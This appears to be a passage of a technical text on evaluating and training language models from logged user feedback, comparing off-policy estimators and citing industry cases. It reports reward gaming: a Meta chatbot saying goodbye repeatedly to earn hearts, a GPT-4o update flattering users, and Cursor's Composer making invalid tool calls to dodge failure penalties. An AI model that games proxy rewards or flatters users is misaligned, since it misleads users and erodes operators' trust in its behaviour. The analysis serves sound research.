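Meta used the regression estimator to train a deployed chatbot. Han and colleagues fitted a reward model to a million messages, labelled 1 if the user had left a heart and 0 otherwise. They raised the share of messages with hearts from 0.1 to 10 per cent so that the model had enough positive examples. A 70-billion-parameter language model then generated several responses to each request and learned from those the reward model scored highest. The training used no importance weights. To limit the effect of errors in the reward model, Han and colleagues added a KL penalty and separate reward models for helpfulness and safety.

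Before training, the researchers checked whether the reward model stayed accurate when the policy changed. For ten earlier versions of the chatbot, they compared the reward model's average prediction on 10,000 fixed requests with the change in how often users gave heart reactions in live tests, and found a correlation of 0.95. But none of those versions had been optimised for hearts, so the check did not cover the errors that a policy can learn to exploit during such training.

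In a live experiment with at least a million requests for each version, training with a small weight on hearts raised the rate at which users left hearts by 9.7 per cent. A larger weight raised it by 28 per cent, or about three more hearts per 10,000 messages. The helpfulness score fell by 4 per cent with the small weight and 16 per cent with the larger one. Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. After training with the larger weight, the share of responses with "bye" rose from 0.7 to 2.8 per cent, and the chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still writing. The reward model had correctly learned that messages with farewells get more hearts, but the training wrongly treated this association as an effect of the word.

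In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) reduced this problem by comparing texts shown with the same picture to the same target audience. Advertisers often run several such texts. Jiang and colleagues paired them, marked the one with the higher click rate as preferred, and fitted a reward model to the pairs. Differences between products and pictures cancel within a pair. A model trained to predict click rates directly was worse at ranking similar texts. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) uses a related idea in its formulation of the task, which measures each generated text against the click rate of the human-written text for the same item.

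Two texts in a pair may have reached different people even with the same targeting, because Meta's delivery system favours the texts that perform best. Randomly assigning impressions would rule this out.

Jiang and colleagues then used PPO with penalties for divergence and length to train AdLlama, a seven-billion-parameter model that suggests variations of an advertiser's text. They describe this as one round of offline training, since the model never learned from how its own suggestions performed. In a ten-week randomised experiment with 34,849 advertisers, those with AdLlama had a click rate of roughly 3.3 per cent, against 3.1 per cent for those with a model trained only to imitate good examples. This relative increase of 6.7 per cent was statistically significant ($p=0.03$), and it shows that regression on old logs can improve a real product, at least for short texts and a reward that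 the company wants to increase. However, clicks are only a proxy for sales, which Jiang and colleagues found too rare to use.

### Thumbs-up data and GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several changes in the update, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift. OpenAI did not publish a test of the ratings alone, so their share of the effect is unknown.

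According to the account, the model generated new responses during training and received scores for them. No user had rated those responses, so the scores must have come from a model that predicted ratings. This method is therefore also regression, although the account does not describe the estimator.

Better estimation would probably not have prevented the failure. Before the release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users, and the results looked good. Those users rated the new model's own responses, so the test needed neither a reward model nor importance weights. The test correctly showed that people liked the update in the short term. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' ratings. OpenAI said in an earlier statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term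 feedback".

### Retraining within hours

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, avoids old logs by collecting new ones quickly. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a simplified version of its reward, which is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If a suggestion has probability $p$ of acceptance, its expected reward is

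$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25,$$

so the best policy makes a suggestion only when $p$ exceeds 25 per cent.

Cursor considered a separate model to predict acceptance but chose to apply the policy gradient directly to users' responses. This is importance sampling with every weight equal to 1, which requires the suggestions to come from the model being trained. Cursor therefore releases each new version to users and collects their responses, which takes between one and a half and two hours. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. If the number of requests stayed the same, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since $0.79\times1.28\approx1.01$, and the improvement came from showing fewer unwanted suggestions.

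Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, report that each cycle takes about five hours, including automatic tests before release. In a comparison on live traffic, Composer's edits remained in users' code 2.3 per cent more often, and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.1 per cent. The signal is noisy even with fresh data, so each update needs a large batch.

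Fresh data removes the mismatch between policies but not the faults in the reward. At first, Cursor discarded rows in which Composer had made an invalid tool call. This also removed the negative reward that a failed task normally earned, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor corrected this by counting those rows as failures. In another case, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. An operator who filters an old log can create the same incentive, but will not see its effect until the new model reaches users.

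Few services can copy this approach in full, because it needs enough traffic to fill a large batch within hours and users who react soon after seeing the text. It also exposes users to every new version of the model, which is easier to justify for code suggestions than for medical advice.

### What to record

Most of the missing information takes little space to store when the service produces the text, but an analyst may be unable to recover it later. The service can store a single sampling probability for a policy that picks prompts, and the probability of each token for a response. At four bytes per token, a 500-token response needs two kilobytes.

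The logged probabilities must be the ones the service sampled from, after it applied the temperature and removed unlikely tokens. The temperature is a setting that makes sampling more or less random. Suppose the model gives two words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at every token, and the service samples at a temperature of 0.5, which changes them to about 0.69 and 0.31. If the log holds the original probabilities, the importance weight of a 500-token response is typically wrong by a factor of about 10,000.

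The log should also identify the exact model version, the hidden instructions it received and the decoding settings, and the operator should keep the old models. An analyst can then recompute missing probabilities and use the averaged weights for logs with several versions. The log should also include failed outputs and rows without feedback, and for the rows without feedback it should record whether the user saw the text and had a way to respond.

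A service can learn about users who don't volunteer ratings by asking a random sample of them for one and recording the probability of asking. Dividing each rating by that probability corrects for who was asked. Some will still decline, but the service will know how many declined and which texts they had seen.

### What randomisation costs users

Lawrence and colleagues base their study on a service that shows nearly everyone its best translation but samples translations at random for a small share of its traffic. They used that share only to evaluate systems. It can also improve training, because it gives support to texts that would otherwise never appear. If a service makes a random choice for a share $\epsilon$ of visits, the average cost per visit is

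$$\epsilon\,\big(V_{\text{usual}}-V_{\text{random}}\big).$$

Suppose the film service already has a policy with a click rate of 0.76 and picks one of the three prompts uniformly at random for 3 per cent of its visitors. The uniform choice has a click rate of 0.667, so the service loses about 28 clicks per 10,000 visits. With the old policy, which had a click rate of 0.513, the same randomisation would gain 46 clicks because that policy rarely used the best prompt. It would also double the number of rows with C and cut the per-row variance of the importance sampling estimate of C's gradient from 5.28 to 2.72.

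Uniform choice works less well with 1,000 prompts, because each would appear at random in only one visit in 33,000. The service can instead choose among a short list of promising prompts. For whole responses, it can stop removing unlikely tokens in a small share of conversations. If that share is 1 per cent and the analyst averages the probabilities under the two settings in proportion to their use, no response from the untruncated model can have a weight above 100. The weights can still become extreme once training moves the policy away from that model.

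Live tests that compare two versions of a model already contain useful randomisation. If the service assigns versions at random and records the assignment, both logs cover the same period and the same kinds of user, so the seasonal problem with averaged weights does not arise. To measure effects that take weeks to appear, such as a growing dislike of flattery, the service must keep each user on one version throughout. The experiment then has only as many independent observations as users, however many messages they send.

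Randomising responses can seriously harm a few people even if it lowers the average result by only a fraction of a per cent. A poor film description loses a click, but a randomly chosen answer to a medical question could do far more damage. An operator can limit this risk by randomising only among responses that have passed the usual safety checks, and by not randomising at all on some topics. The log then has no support for other responses on those topics.

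## How can one choose an estimator from the log alone?

Nobody can measure a reward model's bias on actions that the log does not contain. Suppose the film service's log has no rows with prompt C. The target policy uses C 60 per cent of the time, so its click rate would be 0.82 if every visitor clicked on C and 0.22 if none did. The log would be the same in both cases, so any estimate computed from it is wrong by at least 0.3 in one of them. C is missing from 37 per cent of 100-row logs, so the worst-case mean squared error of any method is at least $0.3^2\times0.37=0.033$.

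Every choice of estimator depends on an assumption about the rewards missing from the log. With regression, we assume that the reward model's pattern extends to unseen prompts. Plain importance sampling in effect counts the rewards for those prompts as zero.

### Few actions and a long log

Li, Munos and Szepesvári (2014), in *On Minimax Optimal Offline Policy Evaluation*, prove the general form of this limit for a finite list of actions without contexts. They also compare importance sampling with the simplest regression, a table of average rewards that gives unseen actions a reward of zero. For a policy's value, the mean squared error of importance sampling is exactly

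$$\frac1n\Big(\mathbb E_{\pi_0}\big[w^2\sigma^2\big]+\text{Var}_{\pi_0}(w\,q)\Big),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of an action's reward. In the three-prompt example the two terms are 3.4 and 28.8. On a long log the table avoids the second term, as it did for the gradient, and no estimator has a lower worst-case error in the limit. Nearly nine tenths of importance sampling's error is therefore avoidable.

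The advantage can disappear with many actions. Suppose the logging and target policies both choose uniformly among 1,000 prompts, and every visitor clicks. All weights equal 1, so importance sampling gives the correct click rate of 100 per cent from any log. A log of 500 rows covers only about 390 of the prompts, and the table scores the rest as zero, so it estimates 39 per cent. For this case, Li and colleagues' theorem puts the table's mean squared error at more than 180 times the best achievable worst-case error.

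The results extend to contexts if one treats each pair of context and action as a separate action. When the contexts are varied requests and the actions are whole responses, there are so many pairs that the guarantee for regression is vacuous.

### When no estimator can beat weighting

Wang, Agarwal and Dudík (2016), in *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, prove the worst-case bound given earlier for visitors who never appear twice. In their proof, an independent random draw sets the average reward for each pair of visitor and prompt to either zero or the maximum, so one visitor's response gives no information about another's. An analyst who sees each visitor once cannot distinguish these fixed differences in taste from noise, and the importance weights magnify them in the same way. Importance sampling matches the bound up to a constant factor, and so does the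 doubly robust estimator if its reward model's predictions stay within the range of possible rewards.

This result is compatible with Li and colleagues' because the extra error comes only from context-action pairs that appear too rarely for their rewards to be averaged. A good reward model has a lower error than the bound because it uses similarities between visitors or prompts, which are absent in the worst case.

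The theorem describes how errors scale but does not show which method is better for a particular log. Its lower bound contains a factor of 1/700. With the example's weights and no two visitors alike, the bound is about $0.065/n$, while importance sampling's actual error is $32/n$.

### SWITCH: regression where the weights are large

Wang and colleagues propose an estimator, SWITCH, that uses importance weights up to a threshold $c$ and a reward model above it:

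$$\hat V_{\text{SWITCH}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[w_i\,r_i\,\mathbf 1(w_i\le c)+\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid x_i)\,\hat q(x_i,a)\,\mathbf 1\big(w(x_i,a)>c\big)\Big].$$

The symbol $\mathbf 1$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. With $c=10$, the film service would weight the rows with A and B and use the model's prediction for C. The variance per row falls from 32.1 to 0.24. If the model predicts 0.8 for C, the bias is −0.06, and SWITCH has a lower mean squared error than importance sampling in logs of up to about 8,900 rows. If the model predicts 0.5, the limit is about 550 rows.

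Multiplying each term by its score gives a gradient version, which Wang and colleagues did not study. With the prediction of 0.5, its expected gradient for C is −0.012, the same wrong result as regression, because SWITCH discards the rows that could correct the model.

SWITCH's threshold is the value that minimises the estimated variance plus an upper bound on the squared bias. The bound is the squared bias that would result if the model were wrong by the full range of rewards wherever SWITCH uses it. For C this gives $0.6^2=0.36$, so with the true variances the rule would use the model for C only in logs of fewer than about 90 rows. With 1,000 rows it uses importance weights, which give a standard error of 0.18, even if the model's prediction of 0.8 would have given an error of about 0.06.

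The rule also depends on a variance that the analyst must estimate from the log. In a 100-row log without C, the estimated variance is tiny, so the rule uses importance weights alone and estimates the target policy's click rate at about 0.22 instead of 0.76. If C appears twice and both visitors click, the estimated variance is large and the rule uses the reward model. The rule therefore leaves out the reward model in the logs where it is most needed.

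Wang and colleagues converted ten public classification datasets into bandit problems. On these, a version of SWITCH that uses a doubly robust estimator below the threshold did better overall than regression, importance sampling, the ordinary doubly robust estimator and methods that limit the weights. The automatically chosen threshold did nearly as well as the best one in hindsight. *Minimax Off-Policy Evaluation for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) later proved that, without contexts, a suitable switch estimator comes within a constant factor of the lowest possible worst-case error. In large samples, that estimator reduces to importance sampling.

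### Comparing confidence intervals

In supervised learning, an analyst would compare methods by their errors on held-out data. Here, computing an estimator's error would require the target policy's true value, which is unknown. The reward model's squared error on held-out rows is not a safe substitute because a better fit can produce a worse policy, as London and colleagues point out.

Su, Srinath and Krishnamurthy (2020), in *Adaptive Estimator Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation*, avoid measuring bias. Their procedure, SLOPE, works as follows:

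1. Order the candidates from lowest bias and highest variance to highest bias and lowest variance.
2. For each estimate $\hat\theta_i$, find a margin $m_i$ that its random error is unlikely to exceed.
3. Draw the interval $\hat\theta_i\pm2m_i$.
4. Go down the list for as long as all the intervals so far have a point in common, and choose the last candidate reached.

If the intervals overlap, random error could explain the differences between the estimates. Once a precise estimate falls outside the range that the others allow, its bias must be substantial. Let $B_i$ be an upper limit on a candidate's bias, and suppose that each margin is at least $\kappa$ times the one before. With high probability, the chosen estimate's error is then at most

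$$6\Big(1+\frac1\kappa\Big)\min_i\,(B_i+m_i).$$

The procedure requires only that the $B_i$ increase down the list; their values can be unknown. Su and colleagues applied it to choosing a kernel's bandwidth, a choice that DSO also requires. In their reinforcement-learning tests, SLOPE was competitive with the better of importance sampling and a learned model.

The constant in the guarantee matters for training because SLOPE can choose an estimator whose gradient has the wrong sign. Suppose the film service must choose between full weights and weights clipped at 10 to estimate C's gradient, with no baseline and 1,000 rows. The expected gradient is 0.084 with full weights and −0.096 with clipped weights. With margins of two standard errors, a typical interval runs from −0.21 to 0.37 for full weights and from −0.16 to −0.03 for clipped weights. The intervals overlap, so SLOPE chooses clipping,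 which has the wrong sign. SLOPE would typically need about 3,800 rows to reject clipping.

SLOPE also needs a valid starting point. If the log lacks support for part of the target policy, even the supposedly unbiased estimate is wrong, and comparing the estimates cannot detect the error. Several reward models with unknown biases also have no natural order for SLOPE to use.

The choice of estimator may also need to change as the policy changes during training. *Policy-Adaptive Estimator Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2022) stresses that an estimator's accuracy can vary substantially with the policy being evaluated, and reports better policy selection when the estimator is adapted to each candidate policy.

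### Tests on language models

Bhargava, Jain and colleagues asked in *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (2024) whether old rankings could be used to predict how people would judge a new model. In their setting, a policy picks and ranks $K$ of $L$ candidate responses, and a person reorders them. The policy's value is the probability that the person also puts its top response first.

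Ordinary importance sampling weights each list by the probability of its exact order. Bhargava and colleagues assume that a person's preference depends on which responses are in the list but not on their order, so they weight by the probability of the set instead. If a list contains all the candidates, every such weight is 1.

In simulations with seven candidates and a well-specified reward model, a doubly robust estimator with set weights had the smallest error. Adding noise to the reward model's inputs made regression less accurate than importance sampling, while the doubly robust versions lost less accuracy than regression did.

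They then used 500 prompts from the Nectar dataset, each with seven responses. Phi-3 supplied the logging probabilities, and the target policies were mixtures of Phi-3 and Llama 3. With lists of more than two responses, set weights gave the smallest errors and ordinary importance weights the largest. Regression worked well for pairs because most pairs were nearly evenly matched, so a constant prediction of 0.5 was almost right. Because each prompt had only seven candidates, this test avoids the extreme weights that occur with freely generated text. When the researchers used the estimators to train policies on simulated problems, DPO was among the best methods throughout, so the most accurate evaluation method did not produce the best policy.

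In more recent tests, also, no method was always best. Jin and Syrgkanis compared six ways of combining a confounded log with a small randomised experiment, constructing both by resampling summaries that 20 language models had written of 48 news articles. With 2,000 log rows and 20 experimental rows, using the log cut the loss due to recommending the wrong model from 0.0170 to 0.0128. With 200 experimental rows, the experiment alone did slightly better than any method that used the log.

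They also measured what a doubly robust correction did to estimates of each model's average score:

| Source of the reward model | Error without correction | Error with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Confounded log only | 0.048 | 0.039 |
| Log and experiment pooled | 0.048 | 0.054 |
| Experiment, with features learned from the log | 0.020 | 0.056 |
| Experiment only | 0.084 | 0.161 |

The correction helped only the model fitted entirely to confounded data. For the other models, the noise it added outweighed the bias it removed. The method in the third row had the smallest error for average scores but was the worst of the six at recommending a model for each article, so the right choice depends on what the estimate is for.

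Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested 13 estimators on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. They compared five policies, one deliberately unhelpful, with GPT-5's scores as the reference. Their regression method generated new responses from each policy and scored them with a cheaper judge, whose scores they had calibrated to a small sample of GPT-5's. On average, it ranked 94.4 per cent of policy pairs correctly, compared with 94.1 per cent for the doubly robust estimator and 38 per cent for self-normalised importance sampling, which did worse than guessing.

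Landesberg and Narayan blame poor coverage of the target policies' typical responses. Wrong probabilities probably contributed too. A copy of the logging policy should have had equal weights throughout, but its effective sample size was only 26 per cent of the log.

Implementation details can matter as much as the choice of estimator. When Xiang and colleagues switched from neural embeddings to word counts, the doubly robust estimator's error for GPT-4 fell from 0.088 to 0.023, which was lower than OTROPE's error with the original embeddings.

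### Checks and what they miss

Several checks can reveal a bad estimate, but none can certify a good one.

| Check | Warning sign | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Effective sample size | A small fraction of the log | Actions absent from the log, wrong weights |
| Average weight | Far from 1 | Small gaps in support, errors that cancel |
| Weighted residuals of the reward model | Average clearly different from 0 | Errors on absent actions |
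| Agreement between estimators | Differences larger than random error | Errors that the estimators share |

Smoothing the importance weights raises the effective sample size by making the weights more equal, but it adds no information about the target policy, and the weights no longer match the ratio of the two policies' probabilities. When Landesberg and Narayan smoothed their weights, the effective sample size rose from below 1 per cent of the log to above 80 per cent, but importance sampling still ranked only 47 per cent of policy pairs correctly. It is therefore better to compute the effective sample size before any clipping or smoothing.

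They propose another check on coverage, which measures the average log-probability per token that the target policy gives to its own responses and sets a threshold that 90 per cent of them pass. Between 19 and 49 per cent of logged responses also passed when the target policy differed meaningfully from the logging policy. They advise against importance sampling when fewer than 70 per cent pass. But this check can miss an uneven log. In the film example, the target policy gives A and B the same probability, so a threshold that admits 90 per cent of its choices must include both. Every logged row then passes, although C has a weight of 60.

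The average weight is not an independent check if training constrained it to stay near 1. It can also be near 1 when individual weights are wrong, because overestimates and underestimates can cancel.

A residual is the difference between an observed reward and the predicted reward. For the model that is wrong only on C, the unweighted average residual in the log is 0.004, too small to notice in 1,000 rows. Importance weighting raises the expected average to 0.24, with a standard error of 0.095, so the error is often visible. But if C doesn't appear in the log, the weighted average is near zero.

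A gradient needs its own residual check. Suppose the reward model predicts 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7 for A, B and C. Its errors of 0.3, 0.3 and −0.2 cancel under the target policy, so the model gives the correct overall click rate of 0.76. But it gives C a gradient of $0.6\times(0.7-0.76)=-0.036$, which has the wrong sign. Multiplying each weighted residual by the score before averaging reveals the error, because the expected value is then 0.12 instead of zero.

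Agreement between estimators is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. In the earlier example with a bad reward model and a wrongly recorded probability for C, regression gave −0.012 and importance sampling gave −0.024, so they nearly agreed but both had the wrong sign. Estimators also agree on the wrong answer when the recorded reward does not measure what the operator wants. A doubly robust estimate may be close to the regression estimate only because the weights were too small for the correction to have any effect.

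Confidence intervals can be misleading too. In 50 runs, the intervals Landesberg and Narayan computed from uncalibrated judge scores never contained the true value. After they calibrated the scores and included the uncertainty of the calibration, about 95 per cent of the intervals contained it.

### Why the training estimate is too optimistic

Importance sampling is unbiased for a policy chosen independently of the log. A policy trained on the log depends on its accidents. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest estimate on the log. Averaging over possible logs,

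$$\mathbb E[\hat V(\hat\pi)]=\mathbb E\big[\max_\pi\hat V(\pi)\big]\ge\max_\pi V(\pi)\ge\mathbb E[V(\hat\pi)].$$

The estimate is therefore too high on average, or at best correct. Ying, Hao and colleagues (2022), in *On the Reuse Bias in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, call the difference reuse bias and prove that it appears even after one sufficiently small gradient step, unless every log would give the same gradient. The size of the effect follows from a first-order approximation. With a learning rate $\eta$, the true value rises by about $\eta\,g\cdot\hat g$ and the estimated value by $\eta\lVert\hat g\rVert^2$. Since $\hat g$ averages to $g$, the expected difference is

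$$\eta\big(\mathbb E\lVert\hat g\rVert^2-\lVert g\rVert^2\big)=\eta\,\mathbb E\lVert\hat g-g\rVert^2,$$

the learning rate multiplied by the gradient's variance. In the film example with 1,000 rows, the estimated improvement from one small step is on average 75 per cent too large. With 100 rows, it is about eight and a half times the true improvement.

Ying and colleagues also found severe overestimates in grid-navigation tasks with 30 stored trajectories, and the bias grew as the environment became more complex. The corresponding problem for regression is overoptimisation of the reward model.

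### Held-out logs and live tests

An analyst can remove reuse bias by training on one part of the log and evaluating the final policy on another. All of a visitor's rows should go in the same part, since otherwise the policy could be tested on visitors it has memorised. Holding out the most recent weeks also reveals changes in visitors' tastes.

Held-out evaluation avoids the optimism that comes from reusing the training rows, but it is often imprecise. With 500 held-out rows from the film service, plain importance sampling estimates the target policy's click rate with a standard error of 0.25, which is as large as that policy's true advantage over the old one. Self-normalisation reduces the standard error to about 0.09. Choosing the policy with the highest estimate on the same held-out rows also reintroduces optimism. If 20 equally good policies have independent errors with a standard deviation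 of about 0.09, the highest estimate will be about 0.17 too high on average. A final comparison therefore needs rows that were not used in the selection.

A held-out log has the same missing actions, confounding and faulty rewards as the training log. New feedback on the target policy's own choices can reveal a reward model's errors on the missing actions. Landesberg and Narayan recommend collecting a few trusted labels for each new policy and testing whether the average residual is zero. Their calibration passed this test for three policies, including the copy, but failed for the unhelpful one, whose average residual was −0.31. When the test fails, they don't report an absolute score until the judge is recalibrated.

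A small live test can be more informative than a large log. If the film service showed 100 visitors prompts from the target policy, it would estimate the click rate with a standard error of 0.043, half that of the self-normalised estimate from 500 held-out rows. The same visits would reveal the reward model that gets the overall click rate right but C's gradient wrong. Its residuals would average near zero, but the product of each residual and C's score would average about 0.12, with a standard error of 0.02.
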